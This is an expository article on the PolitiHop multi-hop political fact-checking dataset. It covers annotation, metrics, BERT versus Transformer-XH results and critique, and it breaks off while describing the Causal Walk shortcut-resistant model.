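# PolitiHop: a dataset for checking political claims against several pieces of evidence

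## What multi-hop fact checking is and why a new dataset was made

PolitiHop is a dataset of 500 political claims for research on automated fact checking. Each claim comes with the article in which the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact checked it, and with the sentences from that article that human annotators judged sufficient for a verdict. Wojciech Ostrowski, Arnav Arora, Pepa Atanasova and Isabelle Augenstein of the University of Copenhagen built the dataset and described it in *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims*, which they posted online on 10 September 2020. They revised the paper twice before the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) published it in August 2021.

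Multi-hop fact checking means verifying a claim by connecting two or more pieces of evidence, none of which is enough alone. A "hop" is a step from one piece to another. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. To confirm that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States, a checker needs one sentence stating that the riots took place in Los Angeles County and another stating that this county has the largest population. Ostrowski and colleagues held that real political claims often have this structure, and they asked whether models built to connect sentences check such claims better than models that read each sentence separately.

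### The task

Checking one claim can take a professional several hours or even days, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2022). The survey divides automated fact-checking into three stages: picking out claims worth checking, finding evidence, and judging the claim, which includes giving reasons for the judgement. PolitiHop starts after someone has chosen the claim and a journalist has gathered the evidence into an article.

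The model receives a claim, the name of its speaker, and an article divided into sentences. It labels each sentence 1 if the sentence is evidence and 0 if not, and labels the whole claim true, half-true or false. The article text leaves out PolitiFact's closing summary, as Ostrowski and colleagues note in the public release of the data, so the model has to find the reasons in the body of the article, among a good deal of background.

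An evidence set is a group of sentences that together suffice for the verdict. A claim can have several sets, because an article may contain more than one independent reason for the same verdict. In 2020 the authors called these groups "chains" and wrote that each sentence follows from the one before it. The published version, *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (2021), calls them sets, and neither its models nor its measures use the order of the sentences. The data record which sentences belong together but not how one leads to the next, so anyone counting reasoning steps has to approximate them by the size of a set.

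PolitiHop requires a model to select evidence sentences as well as predict a label. This is harder than predicting a label alone, but the sentences serve as an explanation, so a reader who doubts the verdict can check a few of them instead of the whole article. Guo and colleagues note that simply calling a claim false often fails to persuade people and can even strengthen their belief in it, and that reasons are needed even more when the verdict comes from a neural network whose workings nobody can follow. But they also consider a list of evidence a rather weak justification, since it does not show how the system got from the evidence to the verdict. That objection applies to PolitiHop, because the sentences a model selects may support the label well even if they had little effect on the model's choice of it.

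### Scoring the answers

Accuracy is the share of claims that receive the right label. On PolitiHop, it makes a weak model look better than it is, because most of the claims are false. Of the 200 claims in the test set, 149 are false, 30 are half-true and 21 are true. A majority baseline, which gives every claim the most common label without reading it, gets 74.5% of them right.

Macro-F1 is less forgiving. For any one label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the claims with that label that the model finds. F1 combines the two:

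F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the three labels, so the 21 true claims count as much as the 149 false ones. The majority baseline has a precision of 0.745 and a recall of 1 on "false", so its F1 there is 0.854. Its F1 on the other two labels is zero because it never predicts them. The average is 0.285, or 28.5 on the usual hundred-point scale. Ostrowski and colleagues report 75.0% accuracy and 28.6 macro-F1 for this baseline, which is what one more false claim in the test set would produce.

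Ostrowski and colleagues also compute precision and F1 for the selected sentences. None of these measures shows whether the model got both the label and the evidence right for the same claim, so they also use the FEVER score, named after the dataset by Thorne and colleagues. A claim counts only if the model predicts the right label and retrieves at least one complete evidence set. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) explains that partial evidence gets no credit and that any one set is enough when a claim has several. Ostrowski and colleagues consider this the best measure for explainable fact checking.

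An invented example shows how far the measures can part. A state senator says that her state has halved its prison population in five years. The article has ten sentences, the right label is false, and annotators have marked two evidence sets:

- Set A consists of sentence 3 (the state held 40,000 prisoners in 2014) and sentence 6 (it held 35,500 in 2019).
- Set B consists of sentence 4 (adults made up 97% of the state's prisoners in 2014) and sentence 9 (the number of adult prisoners fell by a tenth over the next five years).

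A model answers "false" and selects sentences 3, 4 and 8, the last of which is a remark about the senator's campaign. Its answer is correct, so it scores on accuracy. Two of its three sentences are marked as evidence (precision 0.67), and it has found two of the four marked sentences (recall 0.5), for an F1 of 0.57. It gets nothing on the FEVER score because it lacks sentence 6 from set A and sentence 9 from set B. If it had also selected sentence 6, the claim would have counted. The zero seems right, because a starting figure and the share of adults in it do not show how far the prison population fell, so the model cannot have reached "false" from these sentences alone.

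The FEVER score also does not penalize extra sentences. A model that returned all ten sentences would always include a complete set of evidence, so its FEVER score would equal its accuracy. The extra sentences would lower its precision, and Ostrowski and colleagues prevent this strategy in practice by having their neural models select six sentences per article.

### What the earlier datasets lacked

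PolitiHop followed closely on a paper that two of its authors had published earlier in 2020. *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) was the first study of how a model could generate the reasons for a verdict. Atanasova and colleagues trained a model to produce the reasons and the verdict together, using LIAR-PLUS, a collection of 12,836 PolitiFact claims from *Where is your Evidence* (Alhindi, Petridis and Muresan, 2018). For each claim, Alhindi and colleagues had automatically extracted the summary at the end of the PolitiFact article, usually under a heading such as "our ruling", or the last five sentences if there was no summary. They then removed the sentence that revealed the verdict. Adding these summaries to the input of a simple classifier that chose among PolitiFact's six labels raised its average F1 on the test set from 0.25 to 0.37.

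A summary gives the journalist's conclusions but does not identify the sentences in the article that support them, so Atanasova and colleagues had to infer those sentences from the summary. For each claim, they picked the four sentences whose wording overlapped most with the summary, measured by shared pairs of adjacent words, and trained a model to select them. A model that predicted the label from these four sentences reached a macro-F1 of 0.300, compared with 0.313 for one that read the full article body and 0.443 for one that read the human summary. The gap between the first two is small, but Atanasova and colleagues take it as a sign that sentences resembling the summary omit information needed for the verdict. Training a model to select sentences and predict the label at the same time raised the label score to 0.323, still far below the score with the human summary. PolitiHop addresses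 this problem by having people mark the sentences that are sufficient for the verdict, though for a much smaller number of claims.

FEVER already had marked evidence sentences for 185,445 claims, but most of those claims can be checked against a single sentence. Thorne and colleagues had annotators write claims from a Wikipedia sentence and then alter them, for instance by negating them or swapping one person or place for another. Other annotators labelled the results and recorded the evidence. The instructions asked for claims containing a single piece of information, which is probably a large part of why so few need more than one sentence. Thorne and colleagues report that 16.82% need several. The other 83.2% need only one, which Ostrowski and colleagues cite as a weakness of the dataset. Only 12.15% of claims draw on more than one Wikipedia page.

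Other researchers addressed the same problem differently. According to *CFEVER* (2024), which describes a Chinese counterpart to FEVER, researchers objected in a 2020 paper to the high share of single-page claims and created 26,000 new claims for multi-hop reasoning. They again followed FEVER's method of building claims. Because they built the claims to require several hops, their dataset cannot show how often claims in public life require them.

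Augenstein, Lioma and colleagues (2019) had already collected 34,918 real claims from 26 fact-checking websites for an earlier dataset, *MultiFC*. They argued that artificial claims are valuable for research but cannot replace real ones. To supply evidence, they searched Google for the text of each claim and saved up to ten of the resulting pages. Nobody marked which pages or sentences bear on the claim, and Guo and colleagues point out that evidence collected this way may include irrelevant material and may lack what the verdict requires. Researchers can train a model on MultiFC to predict labels (the best one in the original paper reached a macro-F1 of 49.2), but the dataset has no annotations for checking the evidence the model relied on.

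| Dataset | Claims | Where the claims come from | Evidence supplied | Sentences marked by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR-PLUS | 12,836 | PolitiFact | Closing summary of the article | No |
| FEVER | 185,445 | Altered Wikipedia sentences | Introductions of Wikipedia pages | Yes |
| MultiFC | 34,918 | 26 fact-checking websites | Up to ten web pages from a search | No |
| PolitiHop | 500 | PolitiFact | Body of the article | Yes |

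The second column shows that combining real claims with marked sentences has kept PolitiHop small, at five hundred claims. Augenstein (2021), in *Towards Explainable Fact Checking*, a thesis she completed while the PolitiHop paper was still unpublished, called for large datasets for training models that generate explanations. PolitiHop is not large enough to meet that need. It has enough claims to test a model and to examine what evidence real claims require, but few for training one from scratch, so the authors also train on LIAR-PLUS and FEVER.

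Ostrowski and colleagues also overstate the gap somewhat. In the 2020 version, they write that FEVER is the only existing dataset with marked evidence. Guo and colleagues list two earlier datasets of naturally occurring claims that require extracted evidence as well as a label: Hanselowski and colleagues (2019), with 6,422 claims taken from fact-checking, and Wadden and colleagues (2020), with 1,409 scientific claims. PolitiHop's contribution is therefore narrower. It marks, for political claims, whole sets of sentences that together are enough for a verdict, which makes it possible to count how many sentences a verdict takes.

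## What the annotators selected, and what it shows about the claims

The first support for the view that political claims need several pieces of evidence is a count of the sentences annotators picked for each verdict. How much the count shows depends on the instructions the researchers gave them.

### The annotation procedure

An appendix to *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* sets out four steps, which the annotators followed for each article:

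1. They read the claim and the article.
2. They picked the evidence sentences. Each sentence was supposed to follow from the one before, and together they had to be enough to verify the claim and explain the verdict. The sentences were also meant to "sum up the whole article while providing as much evidence as possible".
3. They decided on the veracity label.
4. They opened each relevant link in the article and checked whether the source contained the same evidence.

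Ostrowski and colleagues wanted the fourth step to show how often a checker could find the evidence without relying on PolitiFact, but they collected too little data for a reliable evaluation and left the question for later work. PolitiHop therefore measures how many sentences of a finished article a reader has to combine. A journalist starting from the original sources may need more steps, but the dataset does not measure how many.

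The third step originally included a fourth label, "not enough evidence", which the researchers took from FEVER. The annotators seldom used it and often disagreed about it, so the researchers dropped it and gave the affected claims one of the three remaining labels. When two annotators chose different labels for a claim, a third decided. Every claim in PolitiHop therefore has a definite verdict, including a few for which at least one annotator had thought the article gave too little evidence.

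Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues (2020) released the annotations as a table with one row per instance. Each row holds the claim, its author, the article's sentences, PolitiFact's rating, the annotated label and an identifier that ties the claim to LIAR, the collection of PolitiFact claims behind LIAR-PLUS. The evidence column lists the sentence numbers in each evidence set. Several other columns record the article's links, which sentences they belong to, and which of those sentences matter for the selected evidence. Anyone who wants to take up the abandoned fourth step could start from these columns.

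The description of the release uses the term "reasoning chains", but according to *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims*, the sentences in a set are in the order they appear in the article.

### Two refutations in one article

Ostrowski and colleagues illustrate the dataset with a claim from February 2020 that 20 million Chinese people had converted to Islam after it was proven that the coronavirus does not affect Muslims. The claim came with a video of men reciting what sounds like the Islamic statement of faith. PolitiFact (2020) rated the claim "Pants on Fire", and PolitiHop labels it false. The example has two evidence sets, and the PolitiFact article gives two independent reasons to reject the claim.

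One reason is the age of the footage, which takes three sentences to establish:

- Sentence 5 traces the footage to a Facebook post of 26 May 2019.
- Sentence 6 traces it to a YouTube post of 7 November 2019, whose title speaks of hundreds of converts in the Philippines.
- Sentence 7 adds that both posts appeared before 31 December 2019, when the first report of the outbreak came from Wuhan.

The men in the video cannot have converted because of a disease that nobody had yet reported. Sentences 5 and 6 give the dates of the posts but not of the outbreak, and sentence 7 does not identify the posts it refers to. *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* (Xing, Baldwin and Lau, 2024) uses the same claim in its instructions to annotators and lists these three sentences as the "core reasons".

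The other reason, which begins with sentence 8, is that Muslims are not immune to COVID-19. The article cites reports that Iran had become the second focal point of the disease and that the virus threatened inmates of China's Muslim prison camps. This would refute the claim's premise even if PolitiFact had the dates wrong and the footage were more recent.

The example does require a reader to connect sentences, but less than the size of the sets suggests. Sentence 7 already contains the comparison of dates, and the reader needs the two sentences before it mainly to find out what "both posts" refers to. If the journalist had written that the footage was online before the outbreak, one sentence would have been enough. Sentence 8 contradicts the claim by itself, and the reports from Iran and China matter only to someone who will not take the journalist's word for it. So the number of sentences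 depends partly on how the journalist divided up the argument and partly on how much proof a reader wants. (Neither reason establishes how many people in China converted, so the evidence is "sufficient" only for a reader who expects whoever makes such a claim to support it.)

The example also suggests what counts as a political claim here, since the dataset lists its speaker as "Viral image". Xing and colleagues quote two more claims in their paper, one that Facebook will donate a dollar each time someone shares a photograph of a sick boy, and another that the typical anglerfish is seven feet long. PolitiFact checks online rumours as well as politicians' statements, and PolitiHop contains both.

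### Size, labels and agreement

The training and test claims differ in how many people annotated them, which affects most of the averages:

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 300 | 200 |
| False / half-true / true | 216 / 47 / 37 | 149 / 30 / 21 |
| Annotators per claim | 1 | 2 |
| Sentences per article | 28 | 28 |
| Evidence sets per article | 2.44 | 4.08 |
| Sentences per evidence set | 2.59 | 2.88 |
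| Evidence sentences per article | 6.33 | 11.75 |

Ostrowski and colleagues turn each evidence set of a training claim into a separate example, so 300 claims yield 733 examples. They train on 592 of these and use the other 141 as a development set, to compare versions of a model before the final test. The additional examples provide more training in selecting sentences, but they repeat the same claims and articles.

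For the test claims, the researchers pooled both annotators' sets. The figure of 11.75 evidence sentences per article equals the number of sets times their average size, so it appears to count a sentence once for every set that contains it. Some sets overlap. For one claim that Xing and colleagues mention, one set contains sentences 8 and 10 and another contains sentences 6, 7 and 8. The annotators must therefore have marked fewer than 11.75 different sentences per article on average.

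To measure how far the two annotators of a test claim agreed, Ostrowski and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha. It compares the disagreement between annotators with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance matters in PolitiHop because two people who both answered "false" most of the time would often agree without reading anything.

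Alpha for the labels was 0.638. If both annotators used the labels in the proportions of the final test set, they would disagree on about 41% of claims by chance, and an alpha of 0.638 would mean that they actually disagreed on about 15%, or 30 of the 200. Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure, was 0.637 for PolitiHop and 0.684 for FEVER. Ostrowski and colleagues take the lower value as a further sign that real claims are more complex, but this is weak evidence because the gap is small and the two datasets use different labels. Deciding between "half-true" and "false" is a different kind of judgement from deciding whether Wikipedia supports a statement.

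The annotators agreed much less about the evidence. Alpha for the sentences was 0.437 when the researchers averaged it across articles and 0.400 when they pooled all sentences. If two annotators each mark six of the 28 sentences in an article, which is about the average, an alpha of 0.437 means that they share between three and four. In the 2020 version of the paper, the researchers also scored an annotator as if he or she were a model, and agreement was again lower for the evidence, with an F1 of 52.4 compared with a macro-F1 of 76.3 for the labels.

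Some of this disagreement is harmless. When an article has several sufficient sets, two careful readers can choose different ones, and the FEVER score accepts either. But each set is still one reader's selection, and another reader might well have chosen a set of a different size. Agreement was higher on shorter articles, which Ostrowski and colleagues attribute to those articles having fewer sets, with fewer sentences in each.

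Xing and colleagues had a June 2023 version of GPT-4 select the evidence for 100 PolitiHop claims. Their prompt asked for as few sentences as possible while keeping the selection complete and clear. GPT-4 picked an average of 5.07 sentences per claim, compared with 3.16 in the human sets. It found 75% of the sentences in the human sets, but only 40% of its picks were among them, for an F1 of 0.47. These scores somewhat understate the match, because Xing and colleagues kept one set at random when a claim had several, so a sentence from another valid set counted as a mistake. The comparison suggests that the annotators did not select unusually many sentences, but it doesn't show that every sentence they selected was necessary, since GPT-4 may have been poor at leaving sentences out.

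### How many sentences a claim needs

Ostrowski and colleagues base their main contrast with FEVER on the size of the evidence sets. Against FEVER's 83.2% of claims that need only one sentence, they put the figure for PolitiHop at 24.8%. The 2020 version of the paper gives the full distribution, in percent:

| Sentences in the set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 24.8 | 27.1 | 23.2 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
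| Training | 27.4 | 30.8 | 22.4 | 11.0 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Development | 29.5 | 32.9 | 19.5 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 4.7 |

These are percentages of evidence sets, so 24.8% of the test sets consist of one sentence. They are not comparable with the FEVER figure, which is a percentage of claims. If a claim has one set of four sentences and another of one sentence, a checker can settle it with that one sentence, even though only half of the claim's sets are that small.

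The published figures allow a rough correction. The 300 claims in the training and development data have about 204 single-sentence sets between them. If no claim had more than one of these sets, 204 claims would need only one sentence and the other 96, or 32%, would need several. If the sets were scattered at random, some claims would have two or three and about half would have none. Going by the annotators' own selections, then, at least about a third of the claims need several sentences, and perhaps half do. That is still well above FEVER's 16.82%, but the difference is much smaller than the contrast between 24.8% and 83.2% suggests.

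The test claims do not give a useful minimum, because almost every one of them could have a set with a single sentence. About 202 of their roughly 816 sets are that short, and there are only 200 test claims.

Even the corrected share assumes that a set of three sentences means that the claim needs three. The instructions did not ask for that. The annotators had to choose enough sentences, but nobody told them to stop at the smallest number that would do, and the request to sum up the whole article with as much evidence as possible pushed them towards more. The Facebook claim shows the effect. Xing and colleagues print it with a set of three sentences that PolitiHop's annotators selected:

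- Sentence 9 states that Facebook does not make donations based on the number of shares or comments a post receives.
- Sentence 10 describes the post as an example of a long-running scam.
- Sentence 11 reports that the Better Business Bureau put out a statement about such scams in 2015.

Sentence 9 contradicts the claim completely. The other two explain why such posts exist, which a reader may want to know, but the verdict does not depend on them. In the count by set size, this is a three-sentence set.

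The annotators produced something closer to a good explanation than a minimal proof, so set size is a poor measure of reasoning steps. To find out how many sentences a verdict needs, researchers could remove one sentence at a time from each set and ask new readers whether the remaining sentences are enough to reach the verdict. Ostrowski and colleagues report no such test. The training and development data contain 733 sets, averaging 2.59 sentences each, so the test would take about 1,900 judgements per reader, which is manageable.

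Such a test would probably give different results for different labels. To call a claim half-true, a checker has to know what is right about it as well as what is wrong or missing, and that will often take two sentences. One contrary fact can be enough to show that a claim is false, as it is for the Facebook claim. PolitiHop has 365 false claims and only 77 half-true ones, so most of its evidence sets are for the kind of claim most likely to need only one sentence.

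## Whether a model that connects sentences does better

If verdicts on political claims depend on connecting sentences, a model that can connect them should do better than an otherwise identical model that cannot. *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* reports this comparison, which tests the need for multi-hop reasoning more directly than counting the sentences annotators picked.

### How the two models work

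Both models are built on BERT, a Google language model that was then the usual starting point for such work. BERT turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. Ostrowski and colleagues gave it one sentence of the article at a time, joined to the claim and the speaker's name. An article of 28 sentences therefore yields 28 vectors, each with information from only one of those sentences.

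The simpler model, which the paper just calls BERT, reaches a verdict from these vectors in three steps. For a sentence s with vector h(s):

1. p(label | s) = softmax(Linear₁(h(s)))
2. w(s) = softmax(Linear₂(h(s)))
3. p(label | article) = Σ w(s) × p(label | s), summed over all sentences

"Linear" stands for a layer of learned weights that turns the vector into raw scores, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The first equation gives the probabilities of true, half-true and false based on sentence s alone. The second gives the sentence's importance relative to the rest of the article. The third averages the probabilities across sentences, weighted by importance. If three sentences have importance weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their probabilities of "false" are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the probability for the whole article is 0.54 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.71.

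This average combines the verdicts predicted from each sentence without combining the facts in them. In the invented example of the senator's prison claim, one sentence gives the number of prisoners in 2014 and another gives the number in 2019. Neither figure alone contradicts her, so BERT has too little information to label the claim from either sentence, and averaging the two predictions does not compare the figures.

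Transformer-XH can make the comparison, at least in principle. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer-XH*, introduced "hop" layers, in which each sentence's vector takes in a weighted mix of the others:

m(s) = Σ softmax(q(s) · k(t) / √d) × v(t), summed over the connected sentences t

Here q, k and v are learned transformations of the vectors, and d is the length of k. The product q(s) · k(t) determines how much sentence s draws on sentence t, and v(t) is what s receives from t. The layer then computes a new vector for s from the old one and m(s). After one layer, the vector for the 2019 figure can also include information about the 2014 figure. In a second layer, a sentence can draw on another sentence whose vector already includes information from a third.

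For PolitiHop, Ostrowski and colleagues used a Transformer-XH model that connects every sentence of an article to every other and has three hop layers between BERT and the final steps. Their BERT model is the same but without the hop layers. Both models learn to predict labels and select evidence at the same time, and return the six sentences with the highest weights.

Hop layers can make a large difference when a task requires them. Zhao and colleagues tested Transformer-XH on HotpotQA, a set of questions answered from Wikipedia, many of which need facts from two pages. On the questions that lead from one page to another, Transformer-XH found the exact answer 52.4% of the time, compared with 31.3% for a version of BERT that read each page separately.

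### Two claims apart

PolitiHop shows nothing like that gap. These are the results on the 200 test claims, with the full article as input:

| Training data | Model | Label macro-F1 | Accuracy | Evidence F1 | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR-PLUS | BERT | 57.0 | 76.0 | 32.9 | 13.0 |
| LIAR-PLUS | Transformer-XH | 56.3 | 79.5 | 30.3 | 12.0 |
| PolitiHop | BERT | 44.8 | 76.0 | 47.0 | 24.5 |
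| PolitiHop | Transformer-XH | 43.3 | 75.5 | 44.7 | 23.5 |
| LIAR-PLUS, then PolitiHop | BERT | 57.8 | 79.5 | 45.1 | 23.5 |
| LIAR-PLUS, then PolitiHop | Transformer-XH | 57.3 | 80.5 | 47.2 | 24.5 |

Ostrowski and colleagues emphasize the last row, where Transformer-XH has a FEVER score of 24.5 against BERT's 23.5. They give only percentages, but out of 200 claims these are 49 and 47. BERT leads by two claims in each of the other two training conditions. In the last condition, Transformer-XH labels 161 claims correctly and BERT labels 159, while the majority baseline gets 150 right.

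A difference of two claims is well within sampling error. The standard error for a share p of n claims is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.030, or 3 points, for p = 0.24 and n = 200. This somewhat overstates the uncertainty of the comparison because both models answered the same claims, so only the claims on which one succeeded and the other failed matter. But even if there were only two such claims, both in favour of Transformer-XH, two equally good models would have a half chance of both claims favouring the same model. Reducing the standard error of a single score to 1 point would require about 1,800 test claims.

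Training adds another source of chance because its outcome depends on a random seed, a number that fixes such things as the starting values of new layers and the order of the examples. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that changing only the seed produced sizable differences in BERT's results, especially on small datasets. Ostrowski and colleagues trained each model once, with the seed set to 42. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds on a range of language tasks and found none that was consistently best, although some researchers believe that 42 is better than others. It also warns that a result from a single seed is unreliable when results vary this much between seeds.

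The gap is larger on the development set, where Transformer-XH has a FEVER score of 38.3 (54 of 141 examples) and BERT has 28.4 (40 of 141). But these examples are evidence sets that probably come from fewer than 60 claims, so mislabelling one claim can make a model fail several examples. This set was also used to choose between versions of each model, which makes it a less reliable measure of performance on new claims than the test set.

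The FEVER scores are higher here than on the test set, which is odd because a development example has one acceptable evidence set, while a test claim has about four, any of which should count. Transformer-XH found a complete set for only 49 of the 161 test claims it labelled correctly (30%), compared with 54 of 111 development examples (49%). The test set may have been scored more strictly than the definition requires, though this would presumably affect both models.

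Neither model comes close to the human annotator's macro-F1 of 76.3 on the labels, and the hop layers close hardly any of the gap. On the evidence, Transformer-XH's F1 of 47.2 is not far below the annotator's 52.4. Its precision is higher than the annotator's, at 54.5 against 49.2, probably because its selections could match those of either annotator.

Despite this result, checking the claims may still require connecting sentences, and the hop layers may have failed to learn how. BERT was already trained on a vast amount of text, but the hop layers start from random values, and PolitiHop has only 592 training examples. Extra training data could help to show whether the layers had too few examples or the task doesn't require connecting sentences.

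### What the extra training data contributed

Training on LIAR-PLUS, the larger of the two PolitiFact datasets, before PolitiHop improved label prediction in both models. Label macro-F1 rose from 43.3 to 57.3 for Transformer-XH, which has hop layers, and by about as much for BERT, from 44.8 to 57.8. The FEVER score changed little, rising by a point for Transformer-XH and falling by a point for BERT. Models trained only on LIAR-PLUS predicted labels about as well as those trained on both datasets but were much worse at finding evidence. Further training on PolitiHop, where the evidence sentences are marked, roughly doubled their FEVER scores.

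Ostrowski and colleagues also tested the two models on LIAR-PLUS, and the models' scores were again close. Transformer-XH was slightly ahead on labels (72.6 against 72.0) and evidence (44.6 against 43.5), while BERT had a higher FEVER score (14.5 against 13.4). LIAR-PLUS has thousands of training claims, so a shortage of examples is a less convincing explanation for the similar scores there.

Adding FEVER as a first stage of training had mixed effects. On PolitiHop's test set, Transformer-XH's FEVER score fell from 24.5 to 21.5, but its accuracy rose from 80.5 to 83.0 and its label macro-F1 from 57.3 to 59.9. All three scores fell on the development set. Ostrowski and colleagues conclude that the model cannot use any reasoning skills from FEVER, and suggest that the texts are too different. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ, was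 0.063 between LIAR-PLUS and PolitiHop and 0.278 between FEVER and PolitiHop. They also point out that PolitiHop's inputs are several times longer and that FEVER has the label "not enough info" where PolitiHop has "half-true".

A simpler explanation is that most FEVER claims need only one sentence of evidence, so training on FEVER does little to teach a model to connect sentences. This particular mixture of training data did not help the model find evidence in the experiment, but multi-hop skills might still carry over from one kind of text to another.

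A separate experiment changed the training task rather than the data. When Transformer-XH was trained only to predict labels, it reached a test accuracy of 81.5 and a macro-F1 of 60.6, both slightly higher than when it also learned to select evidence. But its FEVER score dropped to 13.0. It labelled 163 claims correctly but returned a complete evidence set for only 26 of them, so a model can predict PolitiHop's labels well while ranking the evidence badly.

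### How the results compare with the paper's conclusion

*Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* concludes that Transformer-XH "slightly outperforms BERT in most of the settings". Elsewhere it states that neither model clearly outperforms the other, which fits the test results better. Three kinds of training data and five measures give 15 comparisons on each set of claims. Transformer-XH wins 10 on the development set but only 5 on the test set, where BERT has the higher label macro-F1 for all three kinds of training data.

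In their conclusion, Ostrowski and colleagues also state that Transformer-XH is better at finding evidence in particular, because overlapping names easily mislead BERT. To study this, they built an adversarial version of the data. They first cut each article down so that it had no more non-evidence sentences than evidence sentences (the "even split"). Then they replaced each non-evidence sentence with a random sentence, from any PolitiFact article, that mentioned a person, place or organisation also named in the evidence. A model that selects sentences only by matching names would pick these irrelevant ones.

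They then divided the adversarial development examples by how many names the evidence shared with the other sentences. They computed the overlap as |E ∩ N| / |E ∪ N|, where E and N are the sets of names in the evidence and non-evidence sentences. When the overlap was 40% or more, BERT's label macro-F1 was 47.5, compared with 62.0 for examples with less overlap. Transformer-XH's was 63.6 with the higher overlap and 62.5 with the lower. This is some evidence that the hop layers help predict labels, although it again rests on one run and a small sample. The results do not support the statement about finding evidence, because evidence F1 fell by almost the same amount for both models, from 59.1 to 48.5 for Transformer-XH and from 57.7 to 46.2 for BERT.

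The last part of the conclusion is the most important for the question of multi-hop reasoning. It reports that Transformer-XH improves with more than one hop and with more than two returned sentences, which "corroborates the assumption of the multi-hop nature of the task". Atanasova reprinted this conclusion unchanged in her thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022). The researchers had varied the number of hop layers on the even split:

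| Hops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label macro-F1, test | 58.9 | 59.8 | 62.9 | 65.0 | 55.3 | 64.9 | 62.8 |
| Label macro-F1, development | 54.0 | 56.1 | 58.1 | 53.3 | 59.6 | 56.5 | 56.3 |
| FEVER score, test | 33.0 | 32.5 | 31.0 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 35.0 | 33.0 |

One hop gives a higher FEVER score on the test set than two, three or five, and the same score as four or seven. Four hops give the best label score on the test set and the worst on the development set, and five hops do the reverse. Ostrowski and colleagues see no clear pattern here, which is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that a model should learn how many hops each claim needs. Chance explains the results at least as well, and a fall of almost ten points from adding one layer suggests how much these scores can vary.

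The gain from returning more sentences does not support the argument either. Evidence F1 on the test set rises from 15.9 with one sentence to 27.6 with two, 47.2 with six and 51.0 with ten. The annotators marked many sentences in each test article, so a model that returns one or two must miss most of them. BERT's recall would also rise if it returned more. The increase reflects how many sentences the annotators marked and is not evidence that anyone has to connect them.

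### Where connecting sentences should help most

If the hop layers work by combining evidence, their advantage should grow with the number of sentences a verdict requires. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern on FEVER when they compared Transformer-XH with KGAT, another model that passes information between sentences. Transformer-XH's FEVER score was higher by about 3 points on claims with one evidence sentence and 19 points on claims with several.

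On PolitiHop the pattern is reversed. Almost all of Transformer-XH's lead over BERT on the adversarial development examples comes from those with one or two evidence sentences, which should need the least connecting. On these, Transformer-XH's FEVER score was 74.4 (61 of 82 examples) and BERT's was 62.2 (51 of 82). On examples with three or more evidence sentences, the scores were 42.4 (25 of 59) and 40.7 (24 of 59).

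This result suggests that the layers may help in some way other than multi-hop reasoning. Knowing what the other sentences contain is useful for ranking sentences by importance, even when one sentence is enough for the verdict. A sentence about "both posts" is also easier to judge next to the sentences that describe them. The result does not rule out a multi-hop advantage, since set size is only a rough guide to the number of reasoning steps.

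The attention weights, which determine how much each sentence draws on the others, give little sign that the model combines evidence. Ostrowski and colleagues examined the weights in the last hop layer, scaled so that the average in each article was 1. Weights on information from evidence sentences averaged about 1.08, and those on information from other sentences about 0.965. The difference is statistically significant (p < 10⁻³⁰) but small, as the researchers acknowledge. Evidence sentences also contributed as much to non-evidence sentences (1.085) as to one another (1.076). A model that combined evidence would presumably link the evidence sentences more strongly.

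Transformer-XH got its best result in an appendix experiment, where Ostrowski and colleagues put a marker before each sentence to show its position in the article. Neither model had been given this information before. Transformer-XH's test accuracy rose from 80.5 to 84.0, its label macro-F1 from 57.3 to 66.5 and its FEVER score from 24.5 to 26.5. BERT did not improve with the same markers. Its accuracy was 79.0 and its FEVER score 21.5, each ten claims below Transformer-XH's.

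If the positions had helped only by showing which parts of an article usually matter, BERT could have used them too. The gain therefore suggests that Transformer-XH used the relative order of the sentences. But on the development set, Transformer-XH's FEVER score stayed at 38.3 and its accuracy fell slightly, from 78.7 to 78.0. Each model ran on a single graphics card, so it would take little compute to repeat this experiment with several seeds and test whether the advantage is real.

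## What later tests found about shortcuts and about the articles used as evidence

Transformer-XH and BERT may score alike on PolitiHop because both can guess the label without reasoning over the evidence. In *Causal Walk*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhou (2024) found a possible shortcut, a regularity in the data that allows such guessing. A stock sentence beginning "The post was flagged as part" appears 85 times in the training data and is strongly correlated with the label "false". PolitiFact uses this sentence in articles about Facebook posts to note that Facebook had flagged the post in its efforts against false news. The flag is a reason to suspect the post, but it is not evidence about what the post claims.

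The sentence appears in fewer than 85 distinct articles, because the training data repeat an article once for each of its evidence sets. If Zhang and colleagues counted all 592 training examples, the 85 occurrences are about 14% of them and come from roughly 35 articles. A model that always answers "false" would also get most of these claims right without using the sentence.

### Classifying from a path

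Zhang and colleagues designed a model, Causal Walk, to resist shortcuts. It treats the claim and the sentences of the article as points in a network and works in three steps:

1. Starting from the claim, it moves from sentence to sentence for five steps. Learned weights give the probability of each move, and the probability of a whole path is the product of its moves.
2. A second network reads the sentences on the path in order and predicts a label.
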